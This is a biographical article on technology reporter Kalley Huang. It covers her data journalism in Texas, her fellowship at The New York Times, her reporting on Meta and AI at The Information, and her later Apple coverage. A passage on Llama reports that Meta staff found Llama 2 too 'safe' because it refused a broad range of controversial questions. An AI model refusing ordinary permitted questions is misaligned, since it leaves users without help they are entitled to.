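# Kalley Huang: career and reporting of a technology journalist

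## From student data journalism to a New York Times fellowship, 2020 to 2023

Kalley Huang is an American technology reporter who covers Apple for The New York Times from San Francisco. *Huang rejoins NY Times to cover Apple* (Roush, 2025), published on the trade site Talking Biz News, reprints a staff memo by the paper's business editor, Ellen Pollock, that gives her start date as the second week of December 2025. Huang had earlier been a fellow at the Times, then worked for The Information, a subscription news site covering the technology business, before leaving it to return to the Times. Notices of her hiring at The Information in 2023 can give the impression that she still works there.

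Her posts run as follows:

- **2020:** election reporter for The 9th Street Journal in Durham, North Carolina
- **Before August 2021:** reporter for the El Paso Times and The Dallas Morning News
- **Autumn 2021:** data visuals fellow at The Texas Tribune, with bylines there until March 2022, and data editor of The Daily Tar Heel
- **2021–22 academic year:** ProPublica Emerging Reporter
- **Probably June 2022 to spring 2023:** technology reporting fellow at The New York Times
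- **2023 to 2025:** The Information, first as a data reporter and later covering Meta, artificial intelligence and social media
- **Since December 2025:** technology reporter at The New York Times, covering Apple

### Statistics and student newsrooms

Huang is from New York City and has a degree in statistics from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (Roush, 2023, *The Information hires Huang as a data reporter*). She studied journalism alongside statistics and did part of her education at Duke University, in nearby Durham, as a Robertson Scholar. The two universities share this merit scholarship, and its recipients take courses on both campuses.

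Huang was reporting well before she graduated. She covered the 2020 election cycle for The 9th Street Journal, a local news site staffed largely by Duke students. By the time The Texas Tribune announced its fellows for autumn 2021, she had also worked for the El Paso Times and The Dallas Morning News and was writing for The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper at Chapel Hill. She was the paper's data editor that school year. Data reporters find or build datasets and write stories from them, the newsroom work for which a statistics degree is most useful.

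ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, picked her that year as one of six students in its Emerging Reporters Program. The programme aims to make investigative journalism more diverse by helping promising students into it. Each student received a $9,000 stipend, a ProPublica journalist as mentor, and trips to the New York office and to NICAR, the annual data journalism conference. Huang was already at the Tribune when ProPublica chose her, and another member of the class, Kailyn Rhone of Florida A&M University, was a Tribune fellow at the same time.

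### Counting closures in Texas

The Texas Tribune is a nonprofit news organisation that covers the state's politics and policy. Its fellowship was paid, and part time in the autumn. Huang was the only one of the 14 students in her class assigned to data visuals, the team that makes the Tribune's charts, maps and trackers. According to The Texas Tribune's *Top stories from our data visuals team in 2021* (2021), that year the team updated a COVID-19 tracker almost every day, mapped power cuts during the February winter storm and analysed the redrawing of the state's political districts. Huang's Tribune author page lists election results and a tool for looking up an address on the new political maps, but most of her stories there are about the pandemic and children.

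One of the first, which she wrote with Allyson Waller and Mandi Cai in early September 2021, covered school closures. The Texas Tribune reported that at least 45 small districts had stopped in-person classes within weeks of the start of the school year, affecting about 42,000 students. In the week of August 23 to 29, the state recorded 27,353 new cases among public school students, the largest weekly increase of the pandemic up to then. The total for the school year so far was 51,904 cases among students and 13,026 among staff.

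The story acknowledged that those totals were incomplete. Of the 45 districts that had closed, 19 had reported no cases to the state, and the state was withholding the totals of another 22 to protect students' privacy. That left about four districts whose totals a parent could have looked up. The count of closures was also incomplete, because districts didn't have to report them. The Texas Education Agency was compiling an informal list from news reports and what districts chose to share.

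The figure of 45 counted only whole-district shutdowns, so it also missed partial closures. The reporters learned from interviews that small districts tended to shut every campus, while large ones closed a classroom or a grade at a time. Hays Consolidated, south of Austin, moved a class, grade or school to remote lessons for up to ten days if a tenth of its students tested positive within a week, and had recently closed five classrooms. Leander, another district near Austin, had more than 900 cases and had sent home about 20 elementary classes and the sixth grade at three schools, but it kept its campuses open against the advice of its local health authority. Tim Savoy, the Hays spokesperson, told the reporters that planning was harder than it had been the year before, when districts could require masks and the state paid for a virtual option.

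Huang, Cai and the education reporter Brian Lopez also worked on a tracker of COVID-19 cases in schools, which the Tribune updated until March 2022. The tracker, whose final title was *After the omicron surge in early 2022, COVID-19 cases declined in Texas* (2021), drew on counts that two state agencies released every Friday. It carried a similar warning that Houston and Dallas, among the largest districts in Texas, had not reported consistently and that the state revised earlier weeks as late figures arrived. Two districts closed in January without reporting any cases.

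The tracker also needed corrections. One chart showed 947 districts reporting new cases in a single week of September 2021. The Texas Tribune explained in its correction that the right figure was 578, and that 947 was the number of districts that had reported any cases since August 2.

The fullest of the data stories came out on March 15, 2022. Huang and Emily Hernandez, another Tribune fellow, used state records of licensed child care operations to track the industry from before the pandemic to January 2022. The Texas Tribune (2022) found that almost 37% of operations were temporarily closed in May 2020, compared with about 5% in normal times. By January 2022 about 97% of licensed operations were open, but their number had fallen by about 8% since May 2020, and the number of home-based operations had fallen by about 15% since January 2020.

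The story also used "child care deserts" to measure whether families could find a place. The research group Children at Risk defines these as areas with three times more children under five than licensed places. Before the pandemic, 150 of the 254 counties in Texas qualified, and 12 of those had no licensed child care operation. At the start of 2022, 145 counties qualified. The shortage was about as widespread as before even though many providers had closed, probably partly because home-based providers, which declined most, had supplied only about 5% of places. Statewide capacity fell from more than 1.1 million places to under 660,000 in May 2020, then climbed most of the way back.

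Day cares may also offer fewer places than their licenses allow, which the state's records could not show. Phyllis Montoya ran a day care in her home in Pflugerville, near Austin, with room for 12 children. Even after parents began calling again, she limited it to six for safety, and at times she had only two or three. Parents were also turning to nannies. Michelle LaRowe, the head of a Houston nanny agency, said inquiries had doubled, while applications for the work had dropped by three-quarters between November and late January.

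### The New York Times fellowship

Huang next covered technology as a New York Times fellow in San Francisco. The Times introduced the fellowship in 2018 for early-career journalists, who spend a year in the newsroom as full-time staff. Thousands applied for the 2022–23 class, the programme's fourth, and Editor & Publisher carried the paper's announcement that the new fellows would start in June in New York, San Francisco, Washington and London. If Huang joined a regular class, she must have started in June 2022, because she was in her final year of university until that spring and had already been a fellow by April 24, 2023, when Roush reported that The Information had hired her. The report came about five weeks before the fellowship year would have ended.

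She covered youth and technology. Pollock's 2025 memo highlights three of her stories from that time: one on TikTok as a search tool, one on old digital cameras, and one on universities and ChatGPT.

The 2022 TikTok story described how members of Generation Z, born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, used the video app to look things up. Other outlets covered the same habit that summer. Advisor Perspectives' *Gen Z Uses TikTok Like Google, Upsetting the Old Internet Order* (2022), published on July 31, followed a young woman new to New York who wanted a club with a Black crowd and good music and found an event through TikTok. She liked that watching a 15-second clip was faster than opening several tabs or sorting through old articles.

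Later figures give a better sense of how far the habit went. In April 2024, Axios' *Google who?* reported survey data from the research firm YPulse in which 46% of people aged 18 to 24 began a search for information on Google. That share is low for a company so closely identified with search, but it also means that close to half of the age group still went to Google first. TikTok had taken over some of Google's role, but far from all of it.

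Huang's camera story covered a return from new devices to old ones. Digital cameras about 20 years old had become "the hottest Gen Z gadget", according to the memo. These were the compact models people carried before phones replaced them, and their appeal lay in their grainy pictures and printed timestamps. PetaPixel's *Gen Z is Bringing Back Digital Cameras of the Early 2000s* (October 2022) attributed the revival to celebrities such as Bella Hadid, who had made the cameras popular on Instagram. The trend still depended on current technology, since its followers shared their pictures on new apps.

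### ChatGPT reaches the universities

The third story has stayed the most relevant because its subject kept growing. The Times published "Alarmed by A.I. Chatbots, Universities Start Revamping How They Teach" on January 16, 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to typed requests, less than seven weeks earlier, on November 30, 2022. Much of that time fell during the winter holidays, and for many American universities the new term was the first chance to change a syllabus with the chatbot in mind.

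A take-home essay shows what a student can do only if the student wrote it, and ChatGPT could produce a passable one on request. A university could respond by changing its rules on cheating, redesigning assignments so that a chatbot was less help, or teaching students about the tool. Huang's story covered the second and third responses at least as much as the first, and Pollock summed it up as a report on universities "retooling their teaching". The more prominent debate at the time was over whether schools should ban the chatbot outright. The Times ran a piece that month advising against a ban, headlined "Don't Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It.", while Huang's news story reported what institutions had begun to do.

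For example, the University at Buffalo, part of New York's state system, planned to add a discussion of AI tools to the required courses that introduce new students to academic integrity. Kelly Ahuna of the university told Huang, "We have to add a scenario about this," in the January article, which The Irish Times republished. University at Buffalo's *Rise of AI sparks alarm on college campuses* (2023) explains that she wanted students to see a concrete example so that the university could prevent misuse instead of catching it afterwards. This step is modest because it keeps the essay as an assignment and relies on students knowing which uses of AI are allowed.

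Others focused on changing the assignment itself. In August 2023 Bonnie MacKellar, a computer science professor at St. John's University in New York, predicted "a big shift back to paper-based tests" in an Associated Press story that Newsday ran. A supervised exam on paper keeps students from using a chatbot, but it also rules out the longer research and redrafting that a take-home paper allows. Joe Lucia, dean of libraries at Temple University in Philadelphia, had a different worry. He said that use of research tools such as library databases had dropped notably that spring, and that students seemed to be treating chatbots as a quick substitute. Chatbots were a poor substitute because they often made things up at the time, and rules about essays would not have addressed this problem.

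The January story covered universities at the start of a long adjustment, when their responses were mostly plans. It is an early piece of AI reporting in Huang's career, though not necessarily her first. It came out of her assignment, because the Times had asked her to cover young people's use of technology and students were among the first large groups to use ChatGPT for everyday work. Three months later, The Information hired her as a data reporter, the kind of work she had done in Texas.

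## Reporting on Meta and artificial intelligence for The Information, 2023 to 2025

Huang held the data job for less than four months. Roush reported in *Huang moves to Meta beat for The Information* (2023), on August 7, 2023, that she was now covering Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A beat reporter covers one company or subject continuously, and at a company as large as Meta, that mostly means finding employees who will talk or pass on documents.

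In November 2025, about a month before Huang started at the Times, The Information advertised for a Meta reporter. The advertisement, which Roush reprinted in *The Information seeks a Meta reporter* (2025), asked for "two scoops or one high impact feature a month", plus appearances on the site's daily video show and help with newsroom projects. Huang's terms may have been different in 2023. By 2025 she was publishing far more often than the advertisement required, because she also covered routine Meta news such as quarterly results.

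The Information labels some of her stories "Exclusive", meaning that it published them before any other outlet. A missing label is weaker evidence that another outlet was first, because several of her exclusives have an unlabeled companion item under nearly the same headline.

Huang continued her data work on the new beat. For one Meta story, she used LinkedIn profiles to count how many of the people who had written the company's AI papers had left. Another, written with two colleagues, drew on a similar count of OpenAI's staff. In July 2025 she wrote "The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs" for the collection of organisational charts that The Information publishes alongside its articles.

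### How the Meta beat came to include AI

Huang began covering AI at The Information through stories about Meta's products and staff. In early 2024, she and Sylvia Varnham O'Regan had an exclusive on Llama, Meta's family of large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots. On March 25, 2024, she published another exclusive, on how Meta was recruiting AI researchers. Her author note on that story listed her beat as "Meta and social media". By October 2025, her staff page also listed artificial intelligence.

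Her reporting shifted toward AI during 2025. Of five consecutive articles that The Information lists from that spring, two were about Meta's generative AI and three covered facial recognition and quarterly revenue. Five consecutive articles from around the start of July were all about Meta's AI researchers or its new AI lab. That summer she also wrote about other AI companies. She and Natasha Mascarenhas wrote an exclusive, "Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff", about two companies that make AI coding tools. In October she published a long feature on OpenAI.

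Neither Huang nor her editors at The Information have publicly explained why her beat widened, so the link from Meta to AI is an inference from this sequence, though it seems a fairly safe one. Meta rebuilt its AI operations while she was covering the company. In June 2025, she and Cory Weinberg reported for The Information that Meta had completed a $14.3 billion deal with the startup Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang joined Meta to lead its AI team. Anyone covering Meta that summer would have spent much of their time reporting on AI. The advertisement for a Meta reporter also supports this inference, since it puts the company's AI ambitions ahead of its social media apps.

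Ellen Pollock's memo, which Roush reprinted, comes closest to a direct account. It said that Huang had used the Meta beat "to jump into broader stories," and Pollock gave the OpenAI feature as an example. Huang's earlier article on ChatGPT in universities may have helped her get the assignment, but no evidence links the two.

### Llama and the competition for researchers

The Information's story on Llama from early 2024, *Meta Wants Llama 3 to Handle Contentious Questions*, reported that Meta wanted the new model to be more helpful than Llama 2. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 with safeguards that stopped it from answering a broad range of controversial questions. According to people who worked at Meta, senior leaders and some of the model's own researchers thought it now came across as too "safe". Google was being criticized at the time for historically inaccurate responses from its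 Gemini chatbot, so both companies were struggling with how a model should handle sensitive subjects. Meta declined to comment. Most of the article is behind a paywall, and the free paragraphs report opinions inside Meta but not how often Llama 2 refused to answer.

The recruiting story is easier to judge because Michal Valko, one of the researchers in it, has a copy of the whole article on his website. In *Meta Pursues AI Talent With Quick Offers, Emails From Zuckerberg*, Huang (2024) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written personally to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI unit, according to two people who had viewed the emails. Two people who knew about the offers said Meta had offered jobs to DeepMind researchers without interviewing them. Two former employees said Meta had also begun offering higher pay to researchers who threatened to leave. Five former employees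 said its longstanding practice had been to refuse such raises.

Meta again declined to comment, as did Valko. But when he announced his move from DeepMind, Valko had already publicly thanked Meta's AI leaders and "Mark" for their personal involvement. His statement is good support for at least part of what the unnamed sources told Huang.

Huang also counted departures among Meta's Llama researchers. The Llama 2 paper had 68 authors, at least 10 of whom had left the company. The first Llama paper, published 13 months before her article, had 14 authors, at least seven of whom had left. She based these counts on LinkedIn profiles and on people who had worked with the researchers. The article has no equivalent count for OpenAI or DeepMind, so it can't show that Meta was losing researchers faster than its rivals.

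Pay was one likely reason for the departures. Three former employees said Meta's top AI researchers received total annual compensation of around $1 million to $2 million. The previous autumn, OpenAI's recruiters had told some Google researchers to expect $5 million to $10 million, mostly in stock, once a pending share sale went through.

By the summer of 2025 Meta was spending heavily to catch up. Huang and Weinberg had an exclusive on why it was betting nearly $15 billion on Wang, and The Information also gave the exclusive label to her report that Meta had hired four more researchers from OpenAI. Her items on the completed Scale deal and on Meta's announcement of a new superintelligence lab covered public events. ("Superintelligence" is the industry's word for AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities.)

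### Discontent inside Meta's AI group

The recruits were joining an organisation with a morale problem. In July 2025 The Information published an exclusive under Huang's sole byline, "Meta AI Researcher Warns of 'Metastatic Cancer' Afflicting Company Culture". Some indexes date it July 10, but Investing.com's *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025) summarised it on July 9.

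The internal document behind the story was a 2,000-word essay by Tijmen Blankevoort, a research scientist who had resigned from Meta. He had posted it on Workplace, the company's internal bulletin board. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone in the generative AI group, which develops Llama, who truly enjoyed being there, and that most of its staff weren't clear on their mission. NDTV's *"Metastatic Cancer": Meta AI Researcher Slams Company Culture In Exit Memo* (2025) also quotes him as writing, "We are in a culture of fear."

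The essay is one departing employee's view of a large group, but it matches complaints of infighting, burnout and a lack of focus from other members of Meta's AI teams in the preceding months. The group had also grown from around 500 people in March 2024, according to Huang's recruiting story, to nearly 2,000 by the time of the essay, if the two figures cover the same organisation. Investing.com's AI-assisted summary includes no response from Meta.

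On August 15, Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* reported that Meta was planning another overhaul, citing three people familiar with the matter. Two people told her that the company would divide its new AI organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, into four groups: TBD Lab, short for "to be determined"; a products group, whose work would include the Meta AI assistant; an infrastructure group; and Fundamental AI Research, or FAIR, the older lab for long-term research. The story was another exclusive, and Reuters' *Meta plans fourth restructuring of AI efforts in six months* (2025) relayed it with credit to The Information.

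That autumn, Huang and Weinberg reported another exclusive, about a dispute over publishing research at FAIR. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* described a new rule requiring additional review of FAIR's research before publication. FAIR had been fairly free to publish, which matters a great deal to academic researchers. Meta had a commercial reason for the rule, since published research can help competitors and the company wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products.

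Only two people told the reporters about the rule itself, while six said that some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Two of those people said that Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab in 2013, had mused to colleagues in September about quitting as its chief scientist. The rest of the article is behind the paywall. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was reacting partly to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of the superintelligence labs. It also attributes the stricter review to all six people, which overstates the evidence for the rule.

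LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. His departure makes the account of his musings more believable, though it doesn't show how much the publication rule contributed to it.

The job cuts came on October 22. Huang's article, "Meta Cuts About 600 from AI Organization", was not labeled an exclusive. Axios reported the news first, according to *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day. They affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure units but spared TBD Lab. Huang's sources had described these same four groups in August, so the plan she reported seems to have gone ahead largely as they described.

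In a memo to staff quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025), Wang explained that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts spared TBD Lab, which included many of the highly paid recent hires, and that can't have pleased the people outside it. By December, a New York Times report, *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025), described an us-versus-them mentality between Wang's team and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. The report is independent evidence of friction at Meta, although it involves executives more than the researchers in Huang's stories.

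### OpenAI and its former Meta employees

Huang wrote about staff moving in the other direction in *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, with Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo. The Information published it in October 2025 as a "Big Read", without the exclusive label. The opening is free to read. Most of the rest is behind the paywall, but Parekh (2025) quotes it at length in the newsletter post *AI: OpenAI & Meta's revolving doors*.

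About 630 people who had previously worked for Meta listed OpenAI as their current employer on LinkedIn, according to an analysis by The Information. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees, so former Meta staff made up about a fifth. This estimate is rough because it compares LinkedIn profiles with a total headcount, so out-of-date profiles would raise it and employees who aren't on LinkedIn would lower it. OpenAI also had a channel for former Meta employees on its internal Slack, a workplace messaging service.

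Some former Meta employees held senior jobs at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, the former head of Facebook, was OpenAI's CEO of applications. The company's chief marketing officer, head of recruiting and chief technology officer for applications had also worked at Meta. Simo said at her first all-hands meeting that she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta, according to two current employees, but some employees were not reassured.

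The article then had to show that OpenAI was acting more like Meta, which is harder than counting résumés. It relied on conversations with seven current and former employees, and most of its evidence falls under three heads:

- **Growth:** Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive who was then chief product officer, circulated a memo in 2024 with the goal of a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the executives who thought that this put user numbers ahead of the quality of the product, according to one former employee.
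- **Social media:** In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for AI-generated video that doubles as a social network. Meta had added Vibes, a similar feed, to its own AI app days earlier. Some OpenAI employees worried that the company wasn't ready to moderate comments and messages.
- **Advertising:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called ads a "last resort" in 2024. By October 2025 he was saying on a podcast that they were "somewhat distasteful but not a nonstarter" and praising the ones on Instagram. Simo told staff that OpenAI was looking at how ads could benefit users, according to two current employees.

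At the beginning of 2025, an OpenAI staff task force circulated a survey about whether the company's culture was becoming too much like Meta's. It later widened the question to big technology companies in general. A spokesperson for OpenAI responded that it looks for people with "diverse perspectives" when it recruits and is glad to have them debate openly. The statement addressed the complaint about hiring but did not dispute any of the facts.

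There is a fairly good case that OpenAI was coming to resemble Meta, but a weaker one that former Meta employees were the cause. OpenAI had to justify a valuation of half a trillion dollars, and a company in that position would probably want more users and advertising revenue whoever worked there. Altman, who changed his tone on ads, didn't come from Meta. Weil also asked in his memo for ChatGPT to pass the "toothbrush test", a phrase from Larry Page of Google meaning that people should use it every day. Even according to the article, a company of OpenAI's size could hardly avoid hiring from Meta, which had roughly 75,000 employees and was one of the few places where people had built products on such a scale.

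In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT, about three months after the article described employees' fears that it would.

### Headsets, privacy and civil rights

Meta's spending on AI also affected parts of the company that had little to do with chatbots. In July 2024 Huang and Wayne Ma published an exclusive on Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses. *Reality Comes to Meta's Reality Labs* reported that Meta had asked the division's hardware teams to reduce spending by almost 20% between 2024 and 2026, with much of the cut in the first year. Executives had grown more sceptical of the division as AI costs rose.

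The figure came from one former Reality Labs manager, which is thin sourcing for such a widely repeated number. Fortune (2024) was among the outlets that repeated it, rounded up to 20%. On the same day, according to UploadVR's *Meta's AR/VR Hardware Teams Must Reportedly Cut Spending By 20%*, Ma and Huang also reported that Meta planned to release its Quest 4 headset in 2026 and a Quest Pro 2 in 2027. The wider claim that Meta was cutting back on the division has held up. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company's Reality Labs Division* (2026) reported that the company was moving money from some virtual reality products into AI wearables. This doesn't confirm the earlier spending figure, since job cuts are different from hardware budget cuts.

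Huang's exclusive *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* drew on an internal post saying that product teams, rather than privacy teams, would have the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Meta had built up its privacy reviews after high-profile breaches, and executives complained that the reviews slowed launches. In spring 2025, Huang and Catherine Perloff followed with a long feature on Meta's renewed work on facial recognition.

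In January 2025 Huang reported on Meta's plan to break up its civil rights team. Axios (2025) reported that Roy Austin Jr., who had built the small team and led it since 2021, announced his departure on January 10, the same week Meta shut down a fact-checking programme. In a farewell post quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*, he wrote that members of his team would "continue their work" in different parts of the company, which is a gentler description but consistent with a break-up.

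In October 2025, Huang also wrote about a judge's order requiring Zuckerberg to testify in a trial over the harms of social media. The order was public, and her article is not labeled exclusive.

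## Covering Apple for The New York Times since December 2025, and her public statements

The New York Times hired Huang to cover Apple after she had competed with the paper on Meta coverage. In a memo that Roush published on December 12, 2025, Ellen Pollock gave reasons for the choice that mostly concerned Huang's reporting on Meta, which had often included scoops and inside details. Huang had also worked on products such as a premium newsletter, and she already knew the San Francisco bureau from her fellowship. Pollock did not mention any earlier reporting on Apple or the data work that had first taken Huang to The Information.

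The memo also quotes Mike Isaac, the Times reporter who had competed with Huang in covering Meta. He said her reporting "routinely made me jealous" and that he was relieved to have her as a colleague instead of a rival. According to Pollock, Isaac had once said her stories made him sweat.

Editors write these announcements to welcome a new colleague, so outsiders can't learn much from the praise. Isaac's praise counts for a little more because he had been pursuing the same stories, although he and Huang worked for the same paper by the time he gave it. Her published reporting on Meta is better evidence.

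### The Ternus profile

On January 8, 2026, about a month after Huang started, the Times ran a long profile of John Ternus, then Apple's head of hardware engineering, describing him as the likely successor to chief executive Tim Cook. 9to5Mac's *The New York Times profiles Apple’s expected next CEO* and MacDailyNews' *The New York Times profiles John Ternus* (2026) credit it to Huang and her Times colleague Tripp Mickle. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also ran the full text as *The man who could be Apple’s next CEO* (2026).

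The profile opens with a decision from around 2018, when Apple was considering a small laser for its iPhones. The part would improve photos and let the phone map its surroundings but cost about $40 per device. Ternus suggested putting it only in the more expensive Pro models, according to two people familiar with the discussions. He reasoned that Pro buyers were Apple's most loyal customers and would be excited by new technology, while average buyers probably wouldn't care. Huang and Mickle used the episode to introduce him as a careful manager who weighed new features against their cost.

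In the article, three people close to Apple said the company had begun speeding up its succession planning in 2025, and that Cook, who was 65, had told senior leaders he was tired and wanted to reduce his workload. Three people also said he would probably become chair of the board if he stepped down.

Four people close to the company said Ternus was the leading candidate. Two of them said Cook was also preparing other internal candidates, and the reporters named four who might be among them: software head Craig Federighi, services head Eddy Cue, marketing head Greg Joswiak, and retail and human resources head Deirdre O'Brien. The board would make the choice. Apple declined to comment or to make Ternus available, and the board members other than Cook didn't respond.

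Ternus had some obvious advantages. He was 50, the same age Cook was when he took over from Steve Jobs in 2011, and he was the youngest member of the executive team. He had worked on many of Apple's devices and on the global operations that manufacture them. According to heise's *John Ternus*, the four other candidates were all older, so none offered a long-term solution.

The profile left it less clear what kind of chief executive Ternus would make. Six former employees said that people inside Apple knew him more for maintaining products than for developing new ones. Cameron Rogers, who worked in product and software engineering management at Apple until 2022, was the harshest critic to speak on the record. "Has he made any hard decisions? No," Rogers told the Times, and gave the same answer about hard hardware problems. By contrast, Steve Siefert, Ternus's first boss at Apple, recalled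 that Ternus pushed for their team's plan to hold an iMac's glass screen in place with magnets, an unusual technique that met with scepticism.

Neither man was ideally placed to judge the Ternus of 2026. Siefert had retired in 2011, and Rogers had worked in product and software management, while Ternus ran hardware. According to the article, Ternus also led work on the thin iPhone Air and played a key part in the Mac's move from Intel's chips to Apple's own, which began in 2020. That record is hard to reconcile with Rogers's verdict, since the chip move was more than routine maintenance. Still, six people made a similar criticism, which is a fair amount of agreement, and an engineer can be very good at difficult projects without having thought of them.

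### What other outlets had already reported

Huang and Mickle acknowledged that the Financial Times and Bloomberg had already reported on aspects of the succession. 9to5Mac called Ternus's candidacy "an open secret", pointing to years of reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. Fortune cited Gurman's judgment that Ternus became "the most likely heir apparent" once Jeff Williams, Apple's former chief operating officer, was out of contention.

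According to heise, the Financial Times had reported in the autumn of 2025 that Cook would probably step down as early as 2026 in favour of Ternus. The New York Times profile gave no date and discussed only what would happen "if" Cook stepped aside.

Even Cook's chairmanship was fairly predictable. MacDailyNews, which wanted a more daring successor, reprinted its July 2025 forecast that Cook would become chairman when he retired, though it had also expected him to stay for years.

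The profile seems to have added Cook's reported tiredness, the laser story and the detailed assessment by people who had worked with Ternus. The succession story was already in circulation, though, and the Times did not present it as its own scoop.

According to heise, some people speculated that the Financial Times article was a "test balloon", meaning that interested parties had leaked the plan to see how Apple's share price would react. The same doubt about motives applies to the Times's unnamed sources. Three or four sources with access to confidential deliberations are better than one, but the additional sources add little if they all want the same candidate to succeed.

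### Apple's announcement

About three months later, in April 2026, Apple announced that its board had voted unanimously to make Ternus chief executive on September 1 and Cook executive chairman. Cook would stay on as chief executive through the summer to help with the transition. By October, Ternus was giving interviews as chief executive, including one to TIME, which Christoffel (2026) wrote about in *John Ternus talks his involvement with design teams at Apple*.

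The profile was right about the front-runner and about Cook's next job. The reported reason for the change is harder to check. Apple attributed the transition to "a thoughtful, long-term succession planning process" and did not mention tiredness or workload. This is compatible with what the three people told the Times, because a company would be unlikely to announce that its chief executive was tired even if he was.

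Cook's new role could also offset a weakness described in the profile. Ternus had spent his adult life as an engineer and had little exposure to the policy and political side of the job, which for Apple includes President Trump's changing tariffs and the company's dependence on Chinese manufacturing. As executive chairman, Cook would keep some of this work, including talking to policymakers around the world. Apple did not present the arrangement as a way to offset Ternus's inexperience, so the connection is an inference, but it would explain why Cook kept an active role instead of simply chairing the board.

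It is still unsettled whether Ternus is an innovator. Cook said in the announcement that Ternus had "the soul of an innovator", and Apple said he was instrumental in introducing the iPad and AirPods. If Apple's account is accurate, the former employees underrated him. But a company has reason to flatter its next chief executive, and Ternus's record in the job will be better evidence than either account.

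### Siri and Apple's dependence on Google

AI was a side issue in the January profile, which said that Apple had largely been "on the sidelines" while other technology companies spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Five months later, AI was the main subject of *Siri is finally getting AI power*, Huang's sole-byline report on Apple's annual conference for software developers, which opened on June 8, 2026.

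Apple used the 75-minute presentation to reintroduce Siri, its voice assistant. The company said it would release Siri AI, a more conversational version similar to chatbots such as ChatGPT, later in the year. In a recorded demonstration, the assistant researched concert tickets and came up with recipes for a party. Siri AI would work across Apple's devices and have its own app. Apple was also adding features to Apple Intelligence, its wider AI system, such as one that checks a web page for updates and another that splits a restaurant bill.

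Huang's article is useful mainly for the context it adds to the presentation, which every outlet could report. It explains that Apple had already tried to upgrade Siri and build AI into its devices, but had postponed the technology after delays and quality problems. At the conference, the company described its slower approach as a principle. Federighi said that some others seemed to be "pursuing AI for the sake of AI", without clear regard for the people it was supposed to serve. The article reports his argument alongside the earlier delays, which make it look as if Apple was at least partly presenting a setback as a choice.

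The article also said that Apple was using Google's AI models and cloud computing services to power Siri and Apple Intelligence. Other large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their own models and data centres. Renting from Google spares Apple much of that expense, but it makes one of the iPhone's most important features dependent on the maker of Android, a competing phone system.

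Privacy was Apple's other selling point. The company said much of the processing would happen on the device, where personal information is less exposed than in a data centre. Harder requests would go to a cloud network where, Apple said, the data is protected even from Apple. Huang attributed these assurances to the company and did not vouch for them. Her article doesn't explain how Google's cloud services fit into that network, which is probably what a reader worried about privacy would most want to know.

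Huang reported that Apple planned to limit how many images people could generate each day because the feature needs so much computing power. Customers who paid for an iCloud subscription would get a higher limit. She also reported new parental controls over apps, websites and contacts, along with warnings for children who receive or try to send violent content.

In June, Huang was still on the Apple beat that Pollock had announced. The conference report and the Ternus profile are two examples of her coverage, too few to characterise it. A daily newspaper's Apple reporter would normally publish many more articles in six months.

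### Huang in her own words

Huang's staff biography at The Information is written in the usual third person and covers only her beats and education. The livelier descriptions of her work come from Pollock and Isaac rather than from Huang herself.

Her articles are more informative about her reporting methods. The Ternus profile gives the number of sources for each important claim and their reason for wanting anonymity, which was that Apple's deliberations were confidential. Two sources supported the claim about other candidates, and four supported the one about Ternus's lead. Her earlier Meta stories followed the same practice.

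Huang's views on AI are hard to infer from the articles. The phrase "on the sidelines" appears in both Apple stories and is about as close as either comes to a judgment, but it describes how little Apple had done compared with its rivals, not whether it should have done more. The criticism of companies racing ahead is Federighi's, and Huang takes no position on AI risk, safety or regulation in the June article.
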